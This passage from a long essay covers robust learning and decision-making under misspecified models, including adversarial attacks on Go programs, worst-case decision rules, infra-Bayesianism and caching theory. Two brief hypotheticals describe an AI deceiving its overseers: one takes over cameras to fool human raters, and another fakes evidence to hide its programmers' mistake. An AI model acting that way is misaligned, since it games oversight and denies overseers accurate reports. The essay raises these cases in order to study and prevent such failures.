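The defences did make attacks harder, and the long ring almost stopped working when the defender searched more. But after nine rounds, the defender could beat every earlier attacker but still lost to new ones. It seems to have learned the rings one at a time, although they look so alike to a person that a lesson about one should carry over to the next. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust. In their experiment, though, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

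Other fields show a similar pattern. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 16%, but a new attacker found another weak point.

The weakness in Go programs may still exist. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). He had a two-stone head start, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). A month later the former champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best programs by pretending to play stupidly, even after giving them nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his remark, which is a player's opinion rather than a test result.

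A search that finds no failures may have been too short. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (trying to make AI systems do what people want), gives a hypothetical example in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A day's search would then find 16 failures, and a year's search would find 24. Many people using the system for years could find more, as could an attacker with a bigger computer.

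### Telling a story in which the algorithm fails

Christiano also tests algorithms without running them. He proposes one on paper, then tries to tell a concrete story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. He fills in details and checks whether the story contradicts itself or anything he knows about the world. If it doesn't, he changes or abandons the algorithm, even if he considers the story unlikely.

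One such algorithm trains an AI to predict what its cameras would record if it followed a given plan. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the plan with the highest rating. But the AI may come to understand the world better than the raters do. It could then find a plan that takes over the cameras without any rater noticing and makes them show scenes more pleasant than any real outcome. Nothing known about the world rules this out, so Christiano concludes that ratings of this kind are not enough.

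Another story failed Christiano's check at first because it contradicted itself. In it, an AI simulated the world atom by atom, including the computer it ran on, but no computer can simulate itself in such detail. When Christiano gave the AI a coarser model that people still couldn't understand, the contradiction disappeared but the problem remained. Finding a contradiction in one story therefore doesn't show that an algorithm is free of the problem, because a small change to the story may remove the contradiction.

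If a contradiction survives such changes, the fact behind it may be worth encoding. Suppose the papaya learner can choose any labelling of its grid. It would do badly if tasty and tasteless fruit alternated like the squares of a chessboard. The taster knows that papayas aren't like that, because fruit of nearly the same colour and hardness usually tastes similar. Asking why the chessboard pattern is absurd reveals this knowledge, which the designer can then encode, for example as the rectangle rule.

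The method's main advantage is speed. It takes a minute to imagine a person pushing a bicycle across the road between crosswalks, and that story would have been consistent with everything Uber's staff knew. The method can also cover systems that nobody can build yet. Christiano thinks that if an algorithm fails in a simple imaginary case, the complexity of a real case is unlikely to make it work.

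Critics object that the standard is too demanding, since every algorithm fails in some story. They are right if any story is allowed, because the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives a bad case for any learner that sees less than half of the possible items. The standard is usable because a story must fit what the designer knows, so it becomes easier to meet as the designer's knowledge grows. Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment method that meets the standard at only 25 to 50%. He also admits that "plausible" is vague, but points out that cryptographers began with informal stories about how a secret could leak and only later developed exact definitions.

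A story about how an algorithm could fail also doesn't establish how likely that failure is. A spam filter that loses one message in a rare situation is still useful, and a designer who rejected it for that reason might end up with something worse. The strict standard is easier to defend in the cases Christiano has in mind, where a single failure could be permanent, or where an opponent or a powerful optimizer is looking for one. Even in those cases, he expects a method that works on paper to need a lot of experimental work, which could still uncover failures nobody imagined.

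### What a passed test cannot show

Passing many tests is weaker evidence than it seems. An algorithm that fails once in 100 cases still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, a designer needs about three million tests without a failure. These calculations assume that future cases will come from the same source as the tests. They don't hold if an opponent picks the cases or if the designer has retrained the algorithm on those tests.

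Success on a single try is also weak evidence of consistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, and in every family they succeeded at least once in four tries. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

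These figures show that a model can have an ability and not use it reliably, so the average score on single tries is the wrong measure for a designer who needs the right answer every time. The figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts.

The test itself can also be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, an older collection of very hard questions, is marked against reference answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, in which 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. On those questions, a model could score a point by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer.

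Long use also does not replace a deliberate search. Professionals and amateurs had played against KataGo and studied with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either of its weaknesses before the attackers they trained did.

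## Choosing a decision rule when no model can be trusted

Testing may show a designer that a model is wrong but not what should replace it, and the system still has to act. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected payoff under the model. Statisticians, economists and AI researchers have proposed rules that depend less on any one model, though each has drawbacks. A system can copy whichever adviser has done best so far, assume its model is somewhat too optimistic, plan for the worst model in a set, or ask a person.

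### Copying the best adviser

A learner without a good model may still have plenty of advice. The bettor at the races, for example, can soon nearly match the best of the other bettors even if there are a billion of them, according to *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. The standard method is called multiplicative weights. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1, and after each race the bettor updates it:

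new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss).

The loss is the adviser's loss in that race, from 0 to 1, and η is a learning rate. Before the next race, the bettor picks an adviser at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and copies that adviser's bet. With η = 0.69, each lost bet halves an adviser's weight. If three advisers have lost 2, 5 and 7 bets over ten races, their weights are 1/4, 1/32 and 1/128, and the bettor copies the first with probability 86%.

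With N advisers and T races, the bettor's expected total loss exceeds the best adviser's by at most

ln(N)/η + ηT/8.

The proof follows the total weight, which starts at N. If the bettor's expected loss in a race is m, that race multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηm + η²/8). After T races with a total expected loss of M, the total weight is therefore at most N × e^(−ηM + η²T/8). But it can't be smaller than the best adviser's weight, which is e^(−ηL), where L is that adviser's total loss. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

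With the best choice of η, the bound is √(T ln(N)/2). For a billion advisers, this is about 102 over 1,000 races, or 0.10 per race, and about 0.01 per race over 100,000. The number of advisers can be huge because it affects the bound only through its logarithm. The list can even be infinite if the advisers start with unequal weights, and Steinhardt uses this to compete with every possible computer program. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, and η is 1, the weights follow Bayes' rule. Alice used the same method when she learned from her winnings instead of from the coin's likelihoods.

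The proof doesn't depend on where the losses come from. An opponent who knows the method and all the weights could choose the losses, as long as the opponent can't foresee the random draw. To see why the draw must be unpredictable, suppose one adviser always says heads and another always says tails. An opponent who could predict the learner's choice would make it wrong every time, even though one of the two advisers would be right at least half the time.

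This protection leads to unnecessary losses when nobody is hostile. Suppose two advisers independently lose 40% and 60% of their bets, and the bettor sets η for 10,000 races. The worst-case bound on his losses beyond those of the better adviser is 59. He actually loses about 30 more than that adviser, because with such a small η he needs hundreds of races to tell the two apart. If he instead starts with a large η and reduces it in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the race number, he loses only about 3 more, however long the series lasts, but his worst-case bound roughly doubles, to 118. Algorithms that do well against an opponent and much better on steady data are called "best of both worlds" algorithms. They also exist for bandit problems, in which the learner sees only the reward of the lever it pulled.

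The guarantee is of little use if all the advisers are bad. It also compares the learner with them only on the outcomes that actually occurred. If a shop's rival reacts to its prices, last month's sales don't show what would have happened if the shop had followed another adviser from the start.

### Penalizing departures from the model

Sometimes a designer has one model that is probably close to the truth but not exactly right. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule for this case. It imagines an opponent who can replace the model's distribution Q with another distribution P, but who pays a penalty of θ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence D of P from Q. The value of an action with payoff u is then

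min over P of (E_P[u] + θD) = −θ log E_Q[e^(−u/θ)].

The value is close to the ordinary expected payoff when θ is large, because changes to the model are then heavily penalized, and close to the worst payoff possible under the model when θ is small.

A gamble pays 10 with 99% probability and loses 100 otherwise, so its average payoff is 8.9. The alternative is a guaranteed payoff of 5.

| θ | Chance of loss after the opponent's change | Value of the gamble |
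|---|---|---|
| No concern about the model | 1% | 8.9 |
| 100 | 2.9% | 8.0 |
| 42 | 12% | 5.0 |
| 20 | 71% | −14.7 |

The sure 5 is therefore better only if θ is below about 42.

*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) describes the guarantee that comes with this rule. In terms of payoffs, the average payoff is at least the computed value minus θD, whatever the true distribution P is. Suppose θ = 100. If the true chance of loss is 3%, the penalty θD is 1.3, so the gamble is guaranteed to pay at least 6.7 on average, which is also what it actually pays. If the true chance is 10%, the guarantee falls to −6.4 and the actual average is −1. The guarantee weakens gradually as the model gets worse, whereas a guarantee for a hypothesis class stops holding as soon as the true distribution is outside the class.

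But the rule does not protect against possibilities that the model excludes. If the model gives an event zero probability, any distribution that allows the event has infinite divergence from the model, so the imagined opponent never chooses it. If the designer forgot that the other party might refuse to pay, no value of θ will help. The rule only makes the system more cautious about losses to which the model already gives some probability. As Andrews and colleagues point out, it ranks options exactly as someone would who trusted the model completely but counted large losses exponentially more heavily.

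A designer often trusts some parts of a model more than others. Andrews and colleagues give the example of a medical or economic trial run by two teams, one careful and one possibly careless. Their version of the rule lets the designer require the first team's data to match the model in specified ways, and penalize other departures from the model according to their size.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

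If a designer can't single out one model, a credal set can hold many distributions without weighting them. The usual decision rule is then to choose the action whose worst expected payoff over the set is highest:

choose the action a that maximizes the minimum of E_P[u(a)] over all P in the set.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay, illustrates this with a bet. An opponent, Omega, asks a player one of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. The player can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega is very good at predicting both the true answers and the player's bets.

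One player, Bob, is a Bayesian. He has a single joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes that his bet influences neither. Whichever question comes up, this distribution gives yes or no a probability of at least 1/2, so betting on the likelier answer seems to be worth at least 5 cents. Bob therefore always bets. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he will get wrong. His average result per round is

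0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475.

Bob could revise his distribution after a run of losses, but any new distribution of the same kind would again make some bet look profitable.

The other player, Ingrid, has a credal set containing every way in which Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. Whatever she plans to bet, the set includes a distribution in which Omega asks a question she will get wrong whenever such a question exists. In the worst case, betting is worth −$0.475 and declining is worth nothing, so she declines. If she could bet according to a coin toss whose result Omega couldn't predict, she would be right half the time whatever Omega asked, and would earn 5 cents a round on average.

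Infra-Bayesianism, developed by the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, extends this rule to learning. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of a sequence in which every even bit is 0 and the odd bits may follow no computable pattern. A hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which the even bits are 0, with no constraint on the odd bits. Averaging the set into a single distribution would produce definite predictions about the odd bits, so an infra-Bayesian learner keeps the whole set. The learner has a prior over many such sets, and it evaluates a policy by finding the worst case within each set and averaging the results using the prior. A designer can therefore encode one known regularity without modelling everything else.

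Updating these sets takes care, because updating each distribution separately can lead someone to abandon a good plan. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A ticket pays $1 if a yellow ball is drawn. If the ball isn't yellow, the ticket holder guesses whether it is red or black and wins $1 if she is right. If she plans to guess black, her probability of winning is 2/3 whatever the mix, because 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow. If she plans to guess red, it could be as low as 1/3, so black has the better worst case. Now someone draws a ball and tells her that it isn't yellow. If she updates each distribution separately, the worst-case probability is 0 for black, since there may be no black balls, and 1/3 for red. She would therefore switch to red, even though her original plan already allowed for the ball not being yellow.

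The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by recording what the ruled-out outcomes were worth. If there are y yellow balls, that value is y/90, and the learner adds it to the value of each guess. Guessing black is then worth (60 − y)/90 + y/90 = 2/3 for every mix, while guessing red is worth 1/3 in the worst case, so the holder keeps to her plan.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study models that assign each action a set of possible distributions. In every round, an opponent can choose any distribution from the action's set and can react to everything the learner has done. Appel and Kosoy define regret relative to the best payoff that the true model guarantees. Comparing the learner with the best fixed behaviour in hindsight would be too demanding in tasks with many steps, because the unavoidable regret can grow exponentially with the length of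 the task.

Suppose one lever's chance of paying changes unpredictably but never falls below 0.5, while the other's can fall to 0.3. A learner that starts without knowing these limits can still earn about 0.5 a round or more in the long run. If the first lever never falls below 0.7, and the hypothesis class includes a model with that limit, the learner earns at least about 0.7. For two broad families of problems, Appel and Kosoy prove that total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether a fast algorithm can achieve the same rate in tasks with many steps.

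### Is worst-case reasoning too cautious?

A designer who plans for the worst can give up a lot when things go well. Suppose the designer knows only that the gamble's chance of loss is between 0.5% and 5%. At 5% the gamble is worth 4.5, so the sure 5 is better under the worst-case rule. If the chance is really 0.5%, the gamble is worth 9.45, and choosing the sure 5 gives up 4.45. Choosing the gamble gives up at most 0.5, so a designer who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would choose it. The worst-case rule can also fail to distinguish between actions. If the set includes a model in which a meteor destroys everything tomorrow, every action has the same worst case. Minimizing regret avoids this problem because no action would have helped in that model, so every action has zero regret there.

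Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, use regret for a similar reason. Their learner doesn't know how reliable its data are. Its payoff is lowest when the data contain no information, so a learner following the worst-case rule would ignore everything it sees. Minimizing regret avoids this, because ignoring informative data also causes regret. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and a single signal about it is correct with some unknown probability between 1/2 and 1. After a signal that the statement is true, the belief with the smallest worst-case regret is 3/4, halfway between the two extremes.

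This learner eventually finds the truth if its data are even slightly informative, but slowly. Che and colleagues show that its error shrinks roughly as e^(−C√n) after n signals, for some constant C. In large samples, reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% takes about four times as much data. A learner that knew how reliable the data were would need only about twice as much.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, used simulations to measure how much reward a learner gives up by being cautious. The learners chose between two levers, one that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another that did so with probability 0.3, without knowing which was which. In "risky" worlds, the lever with the higher chance of reward also occasionally produced a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets imply that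 this happened on about 1% of pulls and that a run lasted 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian learner did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian learners assumed a probability of either 99% or 1%.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Learner | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
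| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian learner matched a Bayesian with the right prior in dangerous worlds and did far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it gave up nearly all of the better lever's advantage. Always avoiding that lever scores 40 less per run than always pulling it in a safe world and 960 more in a risky one, so avoiding it is the better of these two policies on average only if more than 4% of worlds are risky. A designer who has good reason to estimate the risk at well below 4% should use that estimate.

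In another of their experiments, one lever's chance of paying could vary between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian learner always chose the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It had a lower worst-case regret than Bayesian learners that were each certain of one extreme combination of these chances. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second lever. Their program handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

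### How large should the set be?

The outcome of the gamble depends on θ, and critics object that such numbers are arbitrary. Andrews and colleagues review a result that the Kullback-Leibler form of the penalty follows from a few conditions on a researcher's preferences, but these conditions don't determine the value of θ. The main condition is that a choice between two methods to use if a preliminary test passes should not depend on what the researcher would do if it fails.

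Past data can narrow the choice. Suppose a designer has seen the gamble 50 times without a loss. If the chance of loss were 2.9%, as in the row for θ = 100, such a run would happen 22% of the time, so the designer can't dismiss that distribution. If it were 12%, as in the row for θ = 42, such a run would happen less than 0.2% of the time. The designer therefore has little reason to use a θ of 42 or less, and takes the gamble. This argument assumes that future losses will come from the same source as past ones, so it fails against an opponent who waits for a large stake.

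For some common problems, the best decision rule doesn't depend on how wrong the model might be. *You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) considers an official who must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States after a trial conducted only in Pennsylvania. The official allows for every prior and for every model within some divergence of the assumed one. In large samples, the best estimate of the drug's effect and the best decision about approval are the same as if the model were correct, whatever limit the official sets on the divergence. The possible errors are symmetric around the model, and the cost of a mistake is symmetric too, so leaning in either direction would only make the worst case worse.

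The gamble lacks this symmetry because its bad outcome is much larger than its good one. The result also doesn't cover an official who knows which way the error probably goes, for example because Pennsylvania's patients were younger and the drug works better in the young. Andrews and colleagues' results also suggest that such knowledge matters more than the size of the set. They find that with squared error and no constraints on how the model can fail, the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate remains the best in large samples. If the researcher trusts enough specific features of the data, a corrected estimate is better.

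### Weak guarantees

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak". It returns to the policy that presses a bad button for as long as the bits it sees alternate between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that each press of the bad button adds a loss of 1 and each 1 that appears adds a loss of 10. If, under a hypothesis, the opponent can choose the bits freely, it can show only 1s, for a loss of 10 per round. Alternating bits would give an average loss of only 6 per round, including the bad button. Because alternating bits are not the worst case, the policy still has low regret, even though it would press the bad button forever if the real environment alternated.

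Modelling part of a pattern sometimes helps. The earlier sequence with a 1 at every square-free position is too complicated for an ordinary hypothesis class with finitely many states. But an infra-Bayesian class can contain the simpler rule that every position divisible by 4 or 9 has a 0, with no restriction on the rest. Under that rule, an opponent can show 1s in at most two-thirds of rounds, which gives the learner a loss of 6.67 a round. The square-free sequence has 1s in about 61% of rounds. If the learner also pressed the bad button on that sequence, its total loss would be 7.08 a round. That is more than the 6.67 an opponent could otherwise cause, so a policy with low regret can't have this flaw.

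The essay also describes a problem with good luck. Suppose a learner has found that a hot stove burns, and expects the worst from everything else. If enough good things happen that none of the learner's hypotheses explain, such as the rain stopping or a coin turning up in a pocket, the guarantee no longer applies and the learner might as well touch the stove. One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses that limit the average harm from everything unrelated to the stove. But the average has to be taken over some time span, and if that span is fixed, longer and longer runs of good and bad luck would eventually break any limit. If the span is the learner's whole life, some hypotheses become too harmful to test, such as one in which the stove burns for half a lifetime and then turns things to gold.

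Appel and Kosoy's later bounds show that infra-Bayesian learners can learn quickly, but they don't remove this weakness. On the alternating bits, a learner following the foolish policy loses 6 a round, which is 1 more than it needed to. The guarantee still holds, because under the hypothesis it only limits the loss to about 10 a round.

### Does this belong to game theory?

Some critics say that problems with an opponent belong to game theory because they contain no unknown probabilities to estimate. They add that most environments are not adversarial. For example, people stop clicking on an advertisement because they are bored with the product, not because they want to harm the advertiser.

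This is true of most advertisements, but the bound for multiplicative weights holds for every sequence of losses, including those that nobody chose, so the bettor can use it without believing in an opponent. The two fields are also less distinct than the objection implies. Adusumilli notes that most frequentist analysis rests on Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the method that does best against the least favourable prior, which is also a worst-case rule. The critics are right that protecting against an opponent makes an algorithm perform worse when there isn't one, and "best of both worlds" algorithms are designed to reduce this disadvantage. They also ask why an opponent who can predict everything else should be unable to predict a computer's random numbers. The guarantee fails if those numbers leak, so a designer has to keep them secret.

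### Asking a person

A system that can't tell which model is right can sometimes ask someone who knows more. This idea came up in the comments on *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, where Yudkowsky and Steinhardt discussed the AI that maximizes smiles. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI also realizes that its programmers have drawn the wrong conclusion from its good record, and it fakes evidence to keep them from noticing their mistake. His rough proposal is an AI that is uncertain about what its programmers value and asks them when its models disagree, perhaps after calculating how much an answer would be worth.

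Steinhardt proposes giving an online learning algorithm one more action, "query programmer", which always incurs a small loss, such as 0.001. The loss is small enough that the algorithm queries the programmer whenever it is seriously uncertain, and large enough that it eventually acts on its own.

For a Bayesian AI, the rule is to ask if

E[max over a of u(a)] − max over a of E[u(a)] > c,

where c is the cost of asking. The first term is the expected payoff of choosing after a correct answer, and the second is that of choosing now. Suppose making people happy is worth 1 whatever the programmers want. Covering the world with tiny smiling faces is worth 2 if they want smiles and −1,000 if they want happiness. If the AI gives a small probability p to happiness, it prefers the smiling faces, and a correct answer is worth 1,001p. At a cost of 0.001, it asks if p is above about one in a million.

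The AI's record fits both hypotheses equally well, so it doesn't help here. If the AI starts with p at one in ten million, it covers the world with smiling faces without asking. An AI that follows a worst-case rule is safer in this respect, because it asks as long as the set contains the hypothesis that people want happiness, however unlikely that seems.

A simple guarantee holds under strong assumptions. Suppose that one of N hypotheses is right, the person always answers correctly, and the system asks whenever its remaining hypotheses differ on whether an action is acceptable. Every answer then rules out at least one hypothesis, so the system asks at most N − 1 questions. With 1,000 hypotheses and a penalty of 0.001 per question, the total penalty is less than 1. The system also avoids every action that is a trap under the right hypothesis, without having to try it first.

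Each assumption can fail. If the right hypothesis is missing, the system may find no disagreement among its hypotheses and never ask for guidance. The programmers may not know the answer, or may have to judge a plan from evidence the AI has faked. Steinhardt says that his proposal still needs an upper limit on the regret of the other actions, and that it is no more of a sketch than Yudkowsky's.

Steinhardt doubts that the smile problem would arise, because he expects any agent close to human intelligence to cope with a change of context. A commenter objected that people often fail to cope with such changes. KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups supports this objection.

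Steinhardt's other point, which is harder to answer, is that with no assumptions at all, moving a speck of dust might make the universe explode. Assuming that a program of fewer than 10¹⁵ bits determines the payoff of every action barely helps, because for each such program there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until the present decision and then imposes an enormous penalty. A Bayesian gives these programs a low probability without having evidence against them. A worst-case rule that includes them can find no safe action, and a system that asks for guidance would have to ask about every speck of dust. To act at all, the designer needs to know something about the world that rules these programs out.

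## Finding regularities that rule out the bad cases

Computer memory is an example of how one known fact about the world can rule out bad cases. A computer keeps most of its data in a large, slow memory and copies some of it, in blocks called pages, into a small, fast memory called a cache. If a program requests a page that is in the cache, the computer supplies it at once. Otherwise the request is a miss, and the computer must fetch the page from the slow memory. If the cache is full, the computer must also discard another page to make room, without knowing what the program will request next.

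### Which page to discard

Suppose the cache holds k pages and a program uses k + 1. One page is always missing, and an opponent who knows the rule for discarding pages can request the missing one every time. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, points out that every deterministic rule therefore misses on every request in its worst case. Someone who knew all the future requests could limit misses to about one request in k. Because the deterministic rules all have the same worst case, worst-case analysis gives a designer no reason to prefer one over another.

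Programmers know that real requests cluster. Roughgarden (2014), in *CS264*, gives the example of loops, where a line of code that has just run will probably run again soon. This is a reason to discard the page that has gone unused longest. A simpler rule discards the page that has been in the cache longest, even if the program has just used it. The table shows both rules on a cache with two slots, for a program that keeps returning to page a.

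| Request | Discard the least recently used | Discard the oldest |
|---|---|---|
| a | Miss, cache holds a | Miss, cache holds a |
| b | Miss, a and b | Miss, a and b |
| a | Hit, a and b | Hit, a and b |
| c | Miss, a and c | Miss, b and c |
| a | Hit, a and c | Miss, c and a |
| d | Miss, a and d | Miss, a and d |
| a | Hit, a and d | Hit, a and d |
| e | Miss, a and e | Miss, d and e |

If the requests continue in this way, discarding the least recently used page misses half the time and discarding the oldest misses three quarters of the time.

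One sequence proves little, because other sequences favour the other rule. In 2005 Albers and colleagues found a condition that separates the two rules in general. They describe a program by a function f, where f(n) is the largest number of different pages that any n consecutive requests can include. A program without any clustering has f(n) = n. The more slowly f grows, the more the requests cluster. For a cache of k pages, let

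α = (k − 1)/(f⁻¹(k + 1) − 2),

where f⁻¹(k + 1) is the smallest number of consecutive requests that can include k + 1 different pages. Under a mild condition on the shape of f, no deterministic rule can guarantee a miss rate below α. Discarding the least recently used page never does worse than α in the long run. Discarding the oldest page sometimes does.

The sequence in the table includes three different pages in three consecutive requests, so α is 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. Suppose instead that any n requests include at most √n different pages, rounded up. Then any run of requests that includes three different pages is at least five requests long, so α is 1/(5 − 2), or one third, for a cache with two slots. The sequence a, a, a, b, a, a, a, c, repeated forever, satisfies this condition. Discarding the least recently used page misses on a quarter of these requests, while discarding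 the oldest page misses on three eighths, which is above the limit of one third.

The proof is short for two slots. Suppose the program requests p, then misses on q, and next misses on r. When the computer fetched q, p was the most recently used page, so the computer kept it. The cache held p and q until the next miss, so r must be a third page. There are therefore at least five requests from p to r, and at least three from the miss on q up to, but not including, the miss on r. The argument fails for the other rule because p may have been the oldest page, and the computer would then have discarded it to make room for q.

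The formula simplifies to 1/(k + 1) under the √n condition, so the guarantee gets stronger as the cache grows. A cache of 100 pages misses on at most about 1% of requests. A designer can check the condition by counting the different pages in logs of real programs.

Some programs break this condition. If a program cycles through pages a, b and c with two cache slots, discarding the least recently used page causes a miss every time, while discarding the most recently used page causes a miss only half the time. A designer who knows that a program repeatedly scans a file slightly too big for the cache should therefore choose a different rule. But breaking the condition does less harm here than a false assumption did in the Tempe car, because the function f is used only in the analysis, not to decide which page to discard. Roughgarden (2018), in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, says that most work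 of this kind studies algorithms that run on every input, in the hope that they also do well on many inputs the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Problems that are hard only when the answer doesn't matter

A regularity can also make a problem easier to solve. Suppose a company wants to put depots in some of the towns it serves and assign every town to a depot, keeping the total distance between towns and their depots as small as possible. This clustering problem is NP-hard, so most computer scientists expect that no algorithm can solve every case quickly. Yet simple methods often find sensible clusters in practice.

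One explanation is that the hard cases have no clear clusters. For example, if two depots serve four towns at kilometres 0, 1, 10 and 11 along a road, the best division pairs the first two towns and the last two, for a total distance of 2 km. Every other division totals at least 10 km. Even if the map shows some distances at half their true length, the best division stays the same, because its total rises to at most 4 km. But if there are three towns, at kilometres 0, 10 and 21, pairing the first two gives a total of 10 km and pairing the last two gives 11 km, so a detour that adds 2 km between the first two changes the best division.

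A problem is 2-perturbation-stable if its best solution stays the best whenever each distance is multiplied by its own factor between 1 and 2. According to Roughgarden, several standard clustering problems have fast exact algorithms under this condition. One such algorithm connects all the points with the shortest possible network of links, then chooses which links to cut so that each remaining piece is a cluster.

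A designer can't easily check this condition in advance. The argument for it is that anyone who runs a clustering program expects to find real groups, which shouldn't depend on small measurement errors. This is convincing for someone sorting photographs of cats and dogs, but less so for the company, which needs depots even if its towns are spread out evenly. With three towns, a wrong choice adds 1 km, but in large problems without clear clusters, even a nearly optimal answer can be hard to find.

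An assumption can also be too precise. Suppose that among 10,000 people each pair is acquainted with probability 1/2, except for a hidden group of 1,000 who all know one another. Members of the group know about 5,500 people and everyone else knows about 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 50, so listing the 1,000 people with the most acquaintances will almost certainly find the group. If the members instead know no outsiders, they know only 999 people each, while the others know about 4,500, and the same method lists 1,000 outsiders. The method fails even though the group is now easier to distinguish, because it relied on members having more acquaintances, which was true only under the assumed probabilities. Researchers guard against this with semi-random models, in which chance produces most of the data and an opponent can then change it in limited ways, such as by removing acquaintances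 outside the group.

### Predicting part of a sequence

The caching condition limits how many different pages a program requests but doesn't predict which ones. Much of what designers know is partial in this way. A learner that could find such regularities by itself, without a model of everything else, would need less help from its designer.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies a sequence in which each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. A simpler version has a 0 in every even position. In both, a person would soon learn to predict the even bits. Solomonoff induction predicts by assigning weights to programs. If one of those programs prints the whole sequence, Solomonoff induction's errors are guaranteed to add up to at most about 0.69 times the length of that program in bits, plus a small term.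 But if the odd bits follow no computable rule, no program prints the sequence, and the predictor is misspecified.

Many practical problems have this form. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule that links a film to its label is simple, but nobody has a realistic probability model of all films.

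Solomonoff induction learns the even bits anyway, and Lattimore and colleagues prove the same for any computable rule that fixes the bits in certain positions. The proof concerns programs that have printed the sequence correctly so far and are about to break the rule. Because the rule is computable, another program can detect when it is broken, so each of these programs can be turned into one that prints the sequence so far and then stops. Programs that stop there have a vanishing share of the weight, because most of the weight belongs to programs that continue.

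The theorem requires rescaling the probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to 1. The raw probabilities add up to less than 1 because some programs print the sequence so far and then nothing more. Without rescaling, there are sequences in which every even bit copies the bit before it, but the probability of the correct even bit doesn't approach 1.

The learning can also be slow. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the errors on the even bits can add up to infinity, even though the individual errors eventually become tiny. Laplace's rule of succession has the same property, since after n sunrises it still gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next one will fail. After five thousand years of sunrises, it gives only an even chance that the sun will rise every day for the next five thousand years. A Solomonoff predictor given only sunrises does better and comes to assign a high probability to their continuing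 forever. But some streams of additional information can lead it to predict with certainty that the sun will one day fail to rise, even while it assigns a probability near 1 each evening to a sunrise the next day. Any computable process has probability zero of producing such a stream, so this is a limit on what can be proved more than a practical danger.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov point to a version of the method that takes the inputs as given and predicts only the labels. For the rule that every label is 0, this version's total error stays below a constant. The designer of a film classifier knows which part of the data is the film and which is the label, and can improve the guarantee by telling the learner.

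The same knowledge helps ordinary methods, which matters because no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. Suppose that in the first 100 bits every even bit is 0 and half of the odd bits are 1. Laplace's rule gives the next even bit a 75% chance of being 0 when applied to all the bits, and a 98% chance when applied to the even bits alone.

A rule that holds only most of the time is harder to learn. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves that a predictor more powerful than ordinary Solomonoff induction can learn such rules if they are computable. This predictor uses an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the device. Whether ordinary Solomonoff induction can learn these rules is still an open question.

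### Fitting, criticizing and revising

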